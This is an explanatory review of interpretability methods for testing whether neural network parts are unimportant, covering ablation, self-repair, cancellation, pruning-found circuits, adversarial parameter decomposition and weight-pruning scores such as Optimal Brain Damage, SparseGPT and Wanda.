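The easiest check is to compare the direct effect with the total effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits and its total effect is close to zero, other parts are offsetting the loss, so the small total effect is not evidence that the head does nothing. The comparison fails for a backup that is idle in the intact model, because both of its effects are close to zero.

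Ablating several parts together can expose parts that substitute for one another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image contradicts what the model learned in training. Ablating a group of 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B changed some of the answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, ablating any one head alone would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single ablations still moved the margin behind the answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so recording the margin as well as the final answer would have shown that the individual heads mattered.

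Joint ablations need a control, because removing many parts at once may disrupt a model regardless of what those parts do. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations of an image model's blocks with meaningless disturbances of the same size. Compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

Researchers also need a way to choose which heads to ablate together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) selects groups of heads using only the model's weights, then ablates each group together. It treats a difference between the damage from ablating the group and the sum of the damages from ablating each head separately as the sign of redundancy.

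Effects measured one component at a time can mislead even when they are not zero. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one component's activity is replaced with its activity on another input, the measured effect mixes the component's own contribution with interactions that depend on the state of other components. In the indirect object circuit, components whose importance depends on others could look irrelevant or much more important than they are.

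Gong and colleagues propose testing every part twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of important parts, $S$. A part's score is how much its effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with } S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with } S \text{ intact})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output probabilities. In the example with the larger of A and B, let $S$ be A. Ablating B has no effect while A is present and an effect of 1 once A is gone, so B's score is 1. A part that isn't connected to the output scores 0.

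They also prove that a second test can be necessary, because a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activity, gradient (the effect of a tiny change in the part on the output) and ablation effect in the intact model. In that case, no score built only from these measurements of individual parts can distinguish the two.

On the indirect object task, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by this score. They checked the ranking against the eight known backups. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, which is worse than chance, so the score depends on removing the right heads first.

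To test whether the heads carry out the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the eight highest-scoring heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

The method did less well in 12 other tests. In 11 of them, its scores agreed with the repair that Gong and colleagues measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a set of important parts to remove first, so it can't find two parts that back each other up if nobody suspects either of them.

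## Can parts that seem unimportant be discarded together?

Redundant parts look useless when researchers remove them one at a time, and removing them together exposes the mistake. Parts that cancel each other cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model's output is 5 plus the contributions of two parts, A and B, where A always adds 3 and B always subtracts 3:

| Parts left in place | Output |
|---|---|
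| A and B | 5 |
| A only | 8 |
| B only | 2 |
| Neither | 5 |

Suppose two parts of a network cancel each other's effects on the output. A researcher who removes both at once sees no change and may conclude that neither part does anything, although removing either one alone shifts the output by 3.

If parts A and B cancel each other, deleting both is safe as long as they cancel on every input the model will receive. Recording each as unused is dangerous, because someone who relies on that record to delete only A will change the output.

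The usual test of whether a circuit is sufficient replaces everything outside the circuit at once, so it checks only one of the possible combinations of parts to remove. GPT-2 small has 118 attention heads outside the indirect object circuit, and there are about 3 × 10³⁵ ways to remove some of them and keep the rest.

### How a search can produce a false circuit

Cancellation is a bigger problem when an algorithm chooses which parts to remove, because it can search for the removals that happen to give the right answer. Suppose a model has to answer a yes-or-no question but has no information about the answer. Its six parts add +3, +2, +1, −1, −2 and −3 to the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The total is 0, so the model gives each answer a probability of 50%.

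The intact model cannot do the task, so it contains no circuit that solves it. An algorithm that removes parts can still appear to find one. If the right answer is "yes", the algorithm can remove the three negative parts, which raises the difference to 6 and the probability of "yes" to 99.8%. The three positive parts then look like the circuit. They also pass the usual test of necessity, because removing them from the intact model lowers the difference to −6 and the probability of "yes" to 0.2%. If the right answer were "no", the algorithm could keep the negative parts instead.

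In a real task, the right answer varies with the input, so the remaining parts must also respond to something in the input that predicts the answer. This requirement makes a false circuit harder to find, but a language model has many parts to choose from.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and, to make circuits easier to find, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the main advantage is certainty that the connections are sparse and include no interference weights. The disadvantage is that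 these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An optimiser then set the switches to minimise

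$$\text{task loss} + k \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the optimiser favours small circuits. A switched-off node keeps its average activation over ordinary training text, so this is mean ablation. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At any loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in a dense model that predicted ordinary text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

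Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit from the intact model, and performance on the task collapsed. As the six-part example shows, a false circuit can pass both of these tests. Their most convincing evidence is a prediction about the full model. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A circuit that worked only because effects happened to cancel would be unlikely to lead to a correct prediction like this.

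They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. Among other things, it requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can be set to any value it takes on ordinary text without harming performance. In early results, they found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that the gap is tolerable because unnatural activity should damage performance much more often than improve it. That argument would be strong if the removed nodes had been chosen without looking at the result, but the optimiser searches for sets of removals that give a low loss, so it can find the rare ones that help.

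### Circuits that differ from the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. Drori then checked whether the circuits worked the same way as the models they came from.

One check tested pruning on a nonsensical task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods,", and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means it typically gave the correct word a probability above 95%. The sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a rule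 that the model had no reason to learn. The optimiser presumably combined nodes that track gender with nodes that happen to favour the two target words.

Some nodes also behaved differently after pruning. In a circuit for a simplified indirect object task, one node had negative activations on female names, but in the full model it had positive activations on male names. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token after pruning. The pruned circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were almost inactive on everything except names. An explanation based on the pruned circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

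The circuits could also follow a different rule from the model. The simplified task uses sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", and the two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore get the examples right either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it was mostly using the first name. Drori ran the pruning from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, so they would mispredict the model's behaviour there.

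Layer normalisation causes part of the problem. Removing most nodes lowers its divisor, which magnifies what is left, as in self-repair. A few nodes that each push slightly towards the right answer can then produce a confident prediction. When Drori held the divisors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the divisors does not fully solve the problem. Drori adds that the pruning settings may have happened to suit one model but not the other.

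These results show that the pruning algorithm can produce misleading circuits. They do not show that the circuits Gao and colleagues published are misleading, partly because Drori replaced the values of removed nodes with zero. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean values might have been more faithful, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The results are also not evidence against weight-sparse training itself.

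Drori also tried to measure faithfulness by counting how many of the 20 nodes whose ablation hurt the task most were in each circuit. Every circuit scored badly. But many of the missing nodes seemed to output a roughly constant value that the rest of the model relies on, like the neuron that always outputs about 5, so Drori did not trust this measure either.

One reply to the post, apparently from Gao's team, praised the evidence that nodes change roles but reported that zero ablation had generally given larger circuits than mean ablation in their own experiments. Another reader objected to the earlier work Drori had cited, in which masking alone made networks with random weights do well on vision tasks. The reader argued that anyone who searches enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will find a usable screw, but this does not prove that examining a screw reveals nothing about its purpose.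 The reader also thought the masking result was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that random networks contain small subnetworks that can learn as well as the whole network. Drori replied that those subnetworks are trained, unlike the ones in the cited work, and the reader conceded the point.

A third reply came from a researcher who had seen the same problem in work on splitting a network's weights into parts. The researcher explained that, with enough nodes to choose from, an optimiser can remove important ones whose effects cancel out in exactly the way the task requires. The researcher suggested using an adversary, an optimisation algorithm that searches for the most damaging combination of nodes outside the circuit to remove or leave in. In the six-part example, the adversary would leave the three negative parts in place, and the false circuit would be back at 50%. No choice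 of circuit could do better, because the adversary can always restore any negative part that the circuit leaves out.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use an adversary while they are deciding what the parts of the network are. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, divides up the weights instead of the neurons. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices:

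$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each term, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the incoming activity lies along one direction, $v_c$, and writes a proportional amount along another direction, $u_c$. For example, a subcomponent could detect that the current word refers to a woman and write that fact where later layers can read it. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A leftover matrix holds the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

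A second neural network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. An importance of 1 means that removing the subcomponent at that token would change the output, and 0 means that researchers should be able to remove some or all of it there without changing the output. The training objective penalises importance so that as few subcomponents as possible count as needed on each token. It adds a further penalty on subcomponents that are needed often, which discourages a single subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs.

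To test the estimates, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

Here $g_c$ is the subcomponent's importance and $r_c$ is a freely chosen number. The mask can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be removed entirely. Ideally, the output stays nearly the same, as measured by KL divergence, for every combination of $r_c$ values.

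The cancelling pair from the start of the section fails this test. If A and B both had an importance of 0, the output would be $5+3r_A-3r_B$, which equals 5 only when the two masks are equal. Both parts must therefore count as important, even though removing them together would not change the output.

There are infinitely many masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample them in two ways. Random masks draw each $r_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Adversarial masks start from some values, which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts to raise the KL divergence. For the cancelling pair, random masks shift the output by 1 on average, while the worst mask shifts it by 3. The gap can be much larger when there are many parts. When the researchers trained with random masks alone, an adversary could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. They now train with both kinds, because random masks keep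 training from stalling early and from neglecting the average case.

### Why every combination has to work

A decomposition that explains nothing can easily pass a weaker test, in which researchers remove all the supposedly unused parts at once. In an example from Bushnaq and colleagues, each of 1,000 texts has its own made-up set of weights that reproduces the model's output on that text. Each set is a component with an importance of 1 on its own text and 0 on all the others. One last component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes all the components sum to the model's real weights.

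Removing every unused component now leaves only one, which gives exactly the right output. The components form a lookup table, which looks excellent by the usual standards because each text needs only one component. But the table can be built without examining the inside of the model, and it cannot be used to predict anything about a new text. Requiring every combination to work rules it out, because if the component made up for one text stays on while the model processes another, the two sets of weights add up to something arbitrary and the output changes.

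The strict requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the model needs the subcomponents in a set $S_1$ for one text and those in $S_2$ for another. If the subcomponents outside each set are unused on that set's text, a model with both sets switched on should give the right output on both texts. Researchers could then combine explanations of single predictions into an account of a whole behaviour. With only the weaker test, the merged set could fail on both texts.

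Transcoders can have a similar problem, because they can learn to correct one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of a small model with transcoders trained together to preserve the final output. In the best case, this raised the loss by 0.32 nats. When each transcoder instead received the original model's activity, which did not contain the earlier transcoders' errors, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2 nats. The transcoders worked well only together, so they were not accurate copies of the individual MLPs. The researchers' own decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under either arrangement, although some transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds that the usual penalties for using many latents can encourage unfaithful descriptions.

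### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the layers that convert tokens to and from activity. They split those 28 million into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The other 29,000 or so are spare capacity in the decomposition, so their number doesn't measure how much of the network is useless. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at each token, about 2% of those alive.

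| Subcomponents switched on | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 |
| All | 2.72 |
| Each at a random strength that its importance allows | 2.84 |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

Discarding everything the method marks as unused raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which means the typical probability of the right token falls by about a fifth. The original model was this accurate after about 12% of its training, so the parts marked as unused have a substantial combined effect.

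An adversary can do far more damage by choosing which unused subcomponents to weaken. Bushnaq and colleagues let it adjust the masks for different numbers of steps and measured the KL divergence from the original model:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability could not score above 10.8. At 160 steps or more, the altered model is much worse than this uniform guess because it gives high probability to wrong tokens. Some combinations of supposedly unused parts cannot be discarded, and 20 steps of searching would not have revealed how much damage discarding them does.

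The effect on an explanation is easier to see in a single sentence. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction in three ways, then tested each resulting set with the adversary:

| Masks used while choosing the set | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with only these on | Probability under adversarial masks |
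|---|---|---|---|
| None, so everything else is simply off | 6 | 89.5% | Below 0.05% |
| Random | 14 | Not given | Below 0.05% |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 100% | 44.3% |

The set of six is easy to interpret. Four of its subcomponents carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the next word, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make pronouns more likely. The set also works for "The lady lost". But it is more confident than the full model, which is suspicious. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these six can produce "her" but can't suppress computations that favour other words. The model needs many more subcomponents to do that, and choosing the smaller set means treating them all as irrelevant.

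In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers conclude that this casts doubt on circuits found by most other methods, since few of those methods use an adversary. The warning seems justified, especially given Drori's results, but there is little evidence that it applies so broadly. The researchers examined only a few predictions in one small model, and their larger set still lost some accuracy under attack.

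What counts as a part also depends on the random seed. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different seeds and compared the direction each subcomponent writes to with its closest match in another run. The average similarity was 0.48, against about 0.13 before training and 1 for identical directions. The researchers are unsure whether a single correct decomposition exists. A subcomponent found to be unused in one run might therefore have no counterpart in another, although both runs could describe the model about equally well.

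One reader of the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worried that the method works only for parts that matter on a small share of tokens, whereas the circuits behind something like deception might be active much more often. Someone who was apparently one of the researchers replied that the method had found two subcomponents that the model uses on practically every token. However, it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them were always active. It would then probably count them as important but fail to tell them apart, which is a safer mistake than calling them unused.

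### How strict should the adversary be?

An adversary with complete freedom over which parts to remove would reject some good explanations as well as bad ones. In superposition, circuits that the model isn't using on a given input still add a little interference to the output. These contributions are unrelated, so they mostly cancel. An adversary can undo the cancellation by removing only the contributions that push the output in one direction.

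Suppose 200 inactive parts each shift a logit by 0.03, half of them up and half down, so that together they contribute nothing. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.12, which hardly matters, but an adversary that removes the 100 parts that push it down shifts it by 3. By the strict standard, all 200 parts would have to count as important on every input, and the explanation would include nearly everything, which would make it useless.

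Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit the adversary. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use the same mask settings for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tailor them to the interference in one text. A setting that does damage across many texts is more likely to reflect a systematic flaw. A single sentence has no batch to share settings across, so they let the adversary control only the subcomponents needed somewhere on that sentence and mask the others at random.

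Even a limited adversary may be too strict, because the method tests rank-one pieces separately and several pieces may belong to one mechanism that nobody would split. If A and B were two pieces of one mechanism, it would be reasonable to switch them on and off only together. The pair would pass because its total effect is zero.

Researchers disagree about how strict the test should be. Gao and colleagues accept mean ablation, together with a check that removing the circuit does harm, although they regard some form of causal scrubbing as the eventual goal. Drori considers causal scrubbing a step in the right direction but possibly too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, but they propose asking which combinations of parts someone might realistically remove, and on which inputs the result would matter. For example, erasing a model's knowledge of biology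 should leave its answers on other subjects unchanged. It would not matter much if removing a combination that nobody would choose badly disrupted the model.

This proposal is sensible for editing and explanation. They concede that inactive parts contribute slightly to the output, so an explanation that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful. But the proposal relies on people knowing in advance what they will remove, and pruning algorithms choose combinations that no person would have thought of. Those algorithms also search for favourable combinations, which is how Drori's false circuits arose.

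The collapse at 320 steps is also hard to dismiss as noise. The adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 passages in the batch, so it could not exploit the interference in each passage separately. It had tens of thousands of settings to adjust, however, so it may still have exploited coincidences within the batch. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable. If an adversary finds no harmful mask, one may still exist, and ruling that out would take a formal proof.

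## How do pruning methods score weights, and which weights have been shown to do nothing useful?

Ablating each weight separately in a model with seven billion weights would take seven billion experiments, and testing combinations would take far more. Pruning methods avoid this by giving each weight a score that estimates, with little computation, how much deleting it would damage the model. They then delete the lowest-scoring weights until they reach a target, such as half of all weights. A method may therefore delete a weight that does something, just because it scored lower than others.

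### Size and curvature

The simplest score is magnitude, the weight's distance from zero. It would be a good guide if the model were equally sensitive to all its weights, but a small weight may multiply a very large input or feed something that strongly affects the output.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed scoring a weight by its saliency, the rise in training error when it is deleted. To estimate this without deleting anything, they expanded the error as a Taylor series around the trained weights:

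$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

Here $\delta u_i$ is the change in weight $i$ and $g_i$ is the slope of the error. The curvature $h_{ii}$ measures how sharply the error bends upwards as that weight moves, and $h_{ij}$ measures how much changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. The table of all the $h$ values is the Hessian matrix. Their network had only about 2,600 weights, but its Hessian had 6.5 million entries, so they made three assumptions to simplify the formula. If training has reached a minimum of the error, the slopes are zero and the first term vanishes. If weights do not interact, the third term vanishes. If the error is nearly quadratic, they can ignore everything after that. Deleting a weight changes it by $-u_k$, so its score is

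$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

Magnitude and saliency can put two weights in opposite orders:

| Weight | Curvature | Score by magnitude | Score by saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |

Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, although deleting it should do 100 times as much damage as deleting the second.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits. Deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The sum of the scores predicted the error well for the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the error rose more than predicted, because interactions between weights mattered more and the method had begun to delete larger weights. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no change in performance.

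The scores also suggested that an earlier, larger version of the network could lose a whole layer. Removing that layer multiplied the squared error on the training digits by ten and raised it by 50% on new digits, but the network misclassified fewer of the new digits. Whether the layer did anything useful therefore depends on whether one measures squared error or misclassified new digits.

### Weights that can replace one another

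The assumption of no interaction often fails. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found that the Hessian's interaction terms were often as large as its curvature terms in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps those terms and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. The score is

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

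where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian. If there are no interactions, this equals the Optimal Brain Damage score.

Suppose two weights are both 1, each has a curvature of 1, and their interaction term is 0.9 because they multiply nearly identical inputs. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a score of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a score of 0.095, because when it deletes one weight, it raises the other from 1 to 1.9 to compensate. But deleting both weights raises the error by 1.9, almost twice the 1.0 predicted by adding their Optimal Brain Damage scores.

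Hassibi and Stork compared magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each method chose a different weight to delete. Retraining could not restore the function after they deleted the weight chosen by magnitude or by Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting Optimal Brain Surgeon's choice left a network that made no errors and needed no retraining. When they repeated the experiment from other starting weights, only Optimal Brain Surgeon chose correctly every time. On three benchmark logic problems, it reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without reducing their accuracy.

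A low Optimal Brain Surgeon score means that adjusting the other weights can compensate for deleting a weight. In the two-weight example, the first weight contributed as much as the second. A low score is therefore good evidence that the weight can be deleted, but poor evidence that an explanation of the original network can leave it out.

### Scoring billions of weights

A model with 175 billion weights has a Hessian far too large to compute. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, apply the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to one layer at a time. Instead of the model's error, they try to minimise the change in the layer's output,

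$$\lVert WX-\widehat{W}X\rVert^2$$

where $W$ and $\widehat{W}$ are the layer's weights before and after pruning, and $X$ holds its inputs on some sample text, called calibration data. This removes two of the old assumptions. The error is exactly quadratic in the weights, and the original weights are certainly at a minimum, because there the error is zero. The new assumption is that keeping each layer's output nearly the same on the calibration text will keep the whole model's behaviour nearly the same. The calculation treats a change that later layers ignore as just as bad as an equally large change that they depend on.

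SparseGPT used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of ordinary web text, as calibration data. After it deleted half the weights of OPT-175B, an open language model, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.21, slightly better than the original 8.35. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, raised perplexity to about 43,000 at the same level. The earlier finding that magnitude pruning can remove 30% to 50% of a language model's weights doesn't hold for every model, since OPT-175B tolerated only about 10% and BLOOM-176B about 30%.

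Larger models in the OPT family lost less from pruning with SparseGPT. The perplexity of the smallest, with 125 million weights, rose from 27.7 to 36.9. Gupta and colleagues found that larger models recover less well from attention head ablation. Both findings can hold, because a model can have more spare weights and still depend more on its important heads. SparseGPT removes the weights whose loss does least damage and adjusts the rest, while Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that mattered most on one task.

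Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, simplify the score further. Their method, Wanda, multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

$\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over all the calibration tokens. If a weight of 0.1 has an input of size 100 and a weight of 1 has an input of size 1, Wanda's scores are 10 and 1, so it deletes the larger weight. Such cases are common in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues show that the square of Wanda's score equals SparseGPT's score if the interactions between inputs are ignored. Wanda is therefore close to applying Optimal Brain Damage to each neuron separately.

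| Method | Score for a weight $w$ | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w\rvert$ | All weights have the same curvature and do not interact |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac12 h w^2$ | Training reached a minimum, the error is quadratic, and weights do not interact |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$ | Training reached a minimum, the error is quadratic, and the remaining weights can be adjusted |
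| SparseGPT | $w^2/[(XX^{\top})^{-1}]_{jj}$ | Each layer's output on the calibration text is what matters, and the remaining weights can be adjusted |
| Wanda | $\lvert w\rvert\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ | Each layer's output on the calibration text is what matters, and inputs do not interact |

Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights, so its results are better evidence of what the deleted weights were doing. When Wanda deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26, compared with 7.22 for SparseGPT and 17.29 for magnitude pruning. Wanda's increase is about 0.25 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by 22%. That is a small loss for deleting half the weights, but it shows that together they were doing something. When Wanda deleted 70%, perplexity rose to 84.5. Adjusting the remaining weights brought it down to 29.65, still about five times the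 original.

The calibration text also affects which weights survive. Wanda is not very sensitive to the amount of text, reaching a perplexity of 7.66 with a single passage, but the kind of text can matter a great deal. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) used SparseGPT to delete 60% of a model's weights and got a maths score of 52.2 when calibrating on maths problems, compared with 14.5 when calibrating on C4. Some weights that looked dispensable on web text were apparently important for maths. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) found a much smaller difference in mixture-of-experts models. Calibrating on maths gave 40.8% on a maths test, compared with 38.9% for C4, while C4 did better on a broad test of knowledge, 61.7% to 58.5%. Generic text may often be good enough, but a low score only estimates how little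 a weight matters for the text used to calculate it.

### Interference weights in a trained model

Pruning can show that a model works without a group of weights, but not what any one of them was doing. The best evidence about individual connections concerns virtual weights, particularly the interference weights among them.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, first studied interference weights in small artificial networks. They packed 100 features into 20 dimensions, trained the network twice with different random seeds, and compared the two sets of virtual weights. The useful connections were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds.

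Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the weight that a larger network would have if it didn't need to pack its features. The second is based on whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. Both take a lot of computation to apply in a large model.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, apply the second definition to the one-layer model described earlier. They measure two things for a virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight:

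$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the vector of amounts the weight adds to each token's logit on input $x$, and $p$ is the vector of the model's probabilities for those tokens. $\operatorname{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of those amounts, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. The formula is called the Fisher metric. A weight that raises every logit equally has an effectiveness of zero, as it should, because it changes no probabilities.

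For a weight that connects a source directly to one token's logit, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is how active the source is and $p_j$ is the probability of the target token $j$. This has the same form as Optimal Brain Damage, half the curvature times the weight squared. The curvature is large when the source is often active and the model is unsure about the target.

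Suppose two sources each activate at strength 1 on one token in 1,000. The first has a weight of 2 to a word with a 50% probability on those tokens, and the second has a weight of 5 to a word with a 0.01% probability. The first weight's effectiveness is 0.0005 nats and the second's is about 0.00000125. The larger weight is 1/400 as effective because it promotes a word that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely.

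Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed, so it is positive for a weight that improves predictions and negative for one that worsens them. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Suppose a weight adds 1 to a word's logit, raising the word's probability from 8.4% to 20%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 nats when the word is correct and lowers it by 0.14 nats when it is not, so the weight is helpful only if the word is correct more than 13.5% of the time.

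### "IN" and "utions"

The tokenizer splits ACETYLCHOLINE into several tokens, and the model has to predict "E" after "IN". However, the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set of about 98 million tokens, so any effect this weight has is harmful. Its effectiveness is also about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths through the model make "utions" very unlikely.

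This is unusually good evidence that a connection does nothing useful, because it combines a measurement of the loss, a count of what follows "IN" in the training data, and an explanation of why the weight exists. Training can't adjust each connection from "IN" separately, because only 256 numbers determine all the token's direct connections to a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. If it could, there would have been no reason for this connection to become large.

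Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top connections are also plausible capital-letter endings. But magnitude is not always misleading. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights lead to pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful.

Effectiveness doesn't separate the two kinds of weight perfectly either. Another latent responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones. A third latent detects line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, but position also reaches it through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Someone who saw only one route would conclude that position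 matters a lot for this latent.

### How many virtual weights do nothing useful?

These are the exact figures from the pruning experiment described earlier, which Turner, Wu and Batson measured on text that they had not used to compute the scores:

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The last figure was rounded to 0.1 earlier. The first row is the strongest result, because removing nearly 150 million connections together made almost no difference to the average loss. But the experiment tests only one combination of removals at each level, and other combinations could do more damage.

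The effectiveness of the direct connections from "IN" ranges over ten orders of magnitude and rises smoothly from the weakest to the strongest, with no gap between a useless group and a useful one. Anyone who calls the weaker ones functionless therefore has to choose a cut-off themselves.

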